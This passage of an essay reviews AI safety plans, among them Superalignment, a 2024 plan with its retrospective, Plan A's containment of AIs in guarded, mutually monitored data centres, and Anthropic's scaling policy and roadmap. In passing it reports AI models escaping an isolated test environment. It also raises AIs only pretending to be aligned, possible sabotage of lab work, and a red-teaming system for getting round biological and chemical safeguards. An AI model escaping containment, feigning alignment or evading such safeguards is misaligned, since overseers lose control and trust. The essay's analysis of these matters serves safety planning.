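The technical assumptions have held up better than the organisational ones. AI can now do a fair amount of research, judging by OpenAI's own figures for October 2026, though it is much less reliable at open-ended work. But the plan also assumed that a company in a commercial race would keep giving a fifth of its computing power to a project with no product, and that assumption failed. The plan had a goal, steps and a date, but nobody outside the company could enforce its budget.

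### The 2024 plan and its retrospective

Superalignment was one company's plan. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a three-part retrospective on the forum LessWrong, describes a looser plan that many people in AI safety followed in 2024. They would first buy time, mainly by getting companies to promise to pause if their models became too dangerous. They would then build AI capable enough to speed up research two- or threefold, and use improvised methods to keep it under control. Finally, they would use the AI's work to solve the remaining technical and political problems. The author, who helped write an early description of such promises, admits that the last step got the least effort and that many people hoped to "wing it".

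| Assumption in 2024 | The author's verdict in spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies will accept and keep conditional promises to pause | Mostly wrong: most policies were weaker than Anthropic's, and Anthropic loosened its own |
| There isn't time to solve alignment without AI's help | Looks right, since AI advanced quickly |
| Improvised methods can keep fairly weak AI useful and under control | Held for more capable models than some had expected |
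| People can specify the remaining problems well enough to hand them to AI | Not settled |

The verdicts come from different parts of the retrospective. *Have we already lost?* gives the reasons for pessimism, which also include the American government's hostility to AI safety and the lack of large results from the more ambitious technical research. The author also thought the field had put too many of its people into one company, Anthropic, so an error there would affect most of the field's work. Some readers thought this exaggerated. Another objected that the plan belonged to one group and that others had deliberately worked on alternatives.

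The optimistic part, *Have we already lost?*, argues that concrete examples of danger persuade people better than abstract arguments, and that nobody had yet seen models deliberately sabotage a laboratory's work. The piece dates from April. The incidents disclosed over the summer weren't clearly sabotage, but they make the third assumption in the table look weaker.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal so far is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which describes year by year how governments could handle AI well. The group calls it Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the text, sets out the main steps:

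1. In the late 2020s the two countries agree to regulate AI together. They take control of the supply of new AI chips, trace about 98.5% of existing ones, and put them in data centres that both sides can inspect.
2. From the early 2030s companies train more capable models, up to a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate.
3. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the most brilliant people. These AIs may not be fully trustworthy, so they stay in guarded data centres with slow connections to the outside, and AIs from other companies and countries watch what they do.
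4. The AIs spend years working on alignment, and on other problems such as disease.
5. Around 2040, when people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, they give them control of critical safeguards such as those on nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows, though the AIs could take until 2100 if they needed to.

Unlike most roadmaps, Plan A gives reasons for its dates. Its planners think that going too slowly is also dangerous, because treaties break down, as several nuclear agreements have, and because a country might have hidden the other 1.5% of its chips. They calculate that a secret project with so few chips would need more than a decade to become a serious threat. This estimate depends heavily on how fast a small hidden team could improve its algorithms. If the team matched the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for the whole field, then after about 2.3 years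 it could do as much with 1.5% of the chips as all of them could do at the start (6^2.3 ≈ 1/0.015). The planners' estimate therefore holds only if they are right that isolation and a shortage of chips would greatly slow such a team.

The planners have also tried to keep their steps reversible. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an account of an interview with Kokotajlo, each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build its new centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada, so that either country could destroy the other's new computers without starting a world war. If the agreement collapsed, neither side would keep the computing power it had gained under it. Equipment for inspections would cost several billion dollars at first and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost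 of each new data centre.

Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the loudest objection is that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so there is no reason to make large sacrifices to delay it. Semafor also found critics who dismissed the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. The autumn's mathematical results weakened the timing objection but didn't settle it, since well-informed forecasters still disagree by decades.

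It is too early to judge most of Plan A's assumptions, because they concern events after 2027. The two governments had not made such an agreement by early December 2026. Containment already looks difficult. OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment in 2026, and Plan A would need to contain far more capable models for years. Its data centres would be much better guarded than a company's test environment, but their security would have to stop escapes through undiscovered flaws.

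### Plans that branch

Some plans specify in advance how people will respond to evidence they don't yet have. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is an example. It named dangerous abilities, such as giving substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and the safeguards Anthropic would need before it trained or released a model that had them. In May 2025 the company applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had one of these abilities. Adding safeguards before there is proof is the right approach when an error might be irreversible.

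A trigger has to come early enough to leave time to build the safeguard it calls for. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, that the length of task it can manage doubles every four months, and that the safeguard takes a year to build. Task length will double three times in that year, so the trigger has to be at 160/8, or 20 hours. If the company tests its models only every three months, it might find out up to three months late that they have passed the trigger, so it should lower the trigger to about 12 hours.

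Triggers also fail if the people who set them can move them. *Have we already lost?* concludes that voluntary promises by single companies are unlikely to hold, since a company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors. Anthropic now publishes a separate roadmap of safety goals with target dates, and logs every change. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) was an internal system that could find ways around the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as hundreds of outsiders it paid to look for them. In February 2026 the company set a target date of 1 January 2027 for this goal, with "moderate confidence", and it met the goal on 6 October 2026. A public log lets outsiders see when a company weakens its goals, though it doesn't stop the company from doing so.

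Anthropic also divides its research between different assumptions about how hard alignment is. *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) describes three scenarios. If alignment is easy, existing methods will largely be enough, and the company can concentrate on misuse and other harms. If it is hard but possible, success could depend on a great deal of scientific work. If it is practically impossible, the company's job is to collect evidence of this and persuade the world to stop. A funder might build a similar portfolio of methods, but Anthropic is also betting on the nature of the problem.

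The easy and impossible scenarios might look alike until very late, because an AI that is only pretending to be aligned would also behave well. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that evidence for the worst scenario might be sudden and hard to spot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks the company's approach is great for someone who believes the problems are difficult but within its reach, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if they are much harder. A company that earns its income from new models also has a reason to believe in the easier scenarios.

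Another way to plan without choosing one route is to look for obstacles that many routes share. In *The Plan* (2023), the alignment researcher John Wentworth treats every plan as one possible path and works on the bottlenecks that appear on most of them. Before the transistor was invented, an engineer trying to build a solid-state amplifier couldn't have known which design would succeed, but almost any design would have required quick ways to make prototypes and measure what happened inside them. In AI safety, better tools for examining a model's reasoning would help with gradual release, Plan A and automated alignment research.

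Sutskever originally planned to avoid gradual release but has moved towards it. In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose only goal and product would be superintelligence. It would release nothing before then, which would protect it from the pressure to compete. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that this plan might change, because development might take a long time and because he now saw value in letting people see powerful AI at work, which they find hard to imagine from a description. Patel added that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system had become safe mostly because people used them, found faults and fixed them. Sutskever said that even a company aiming straight for superintelligence would have to release it gradually, so it mainly had to decide what to release first.
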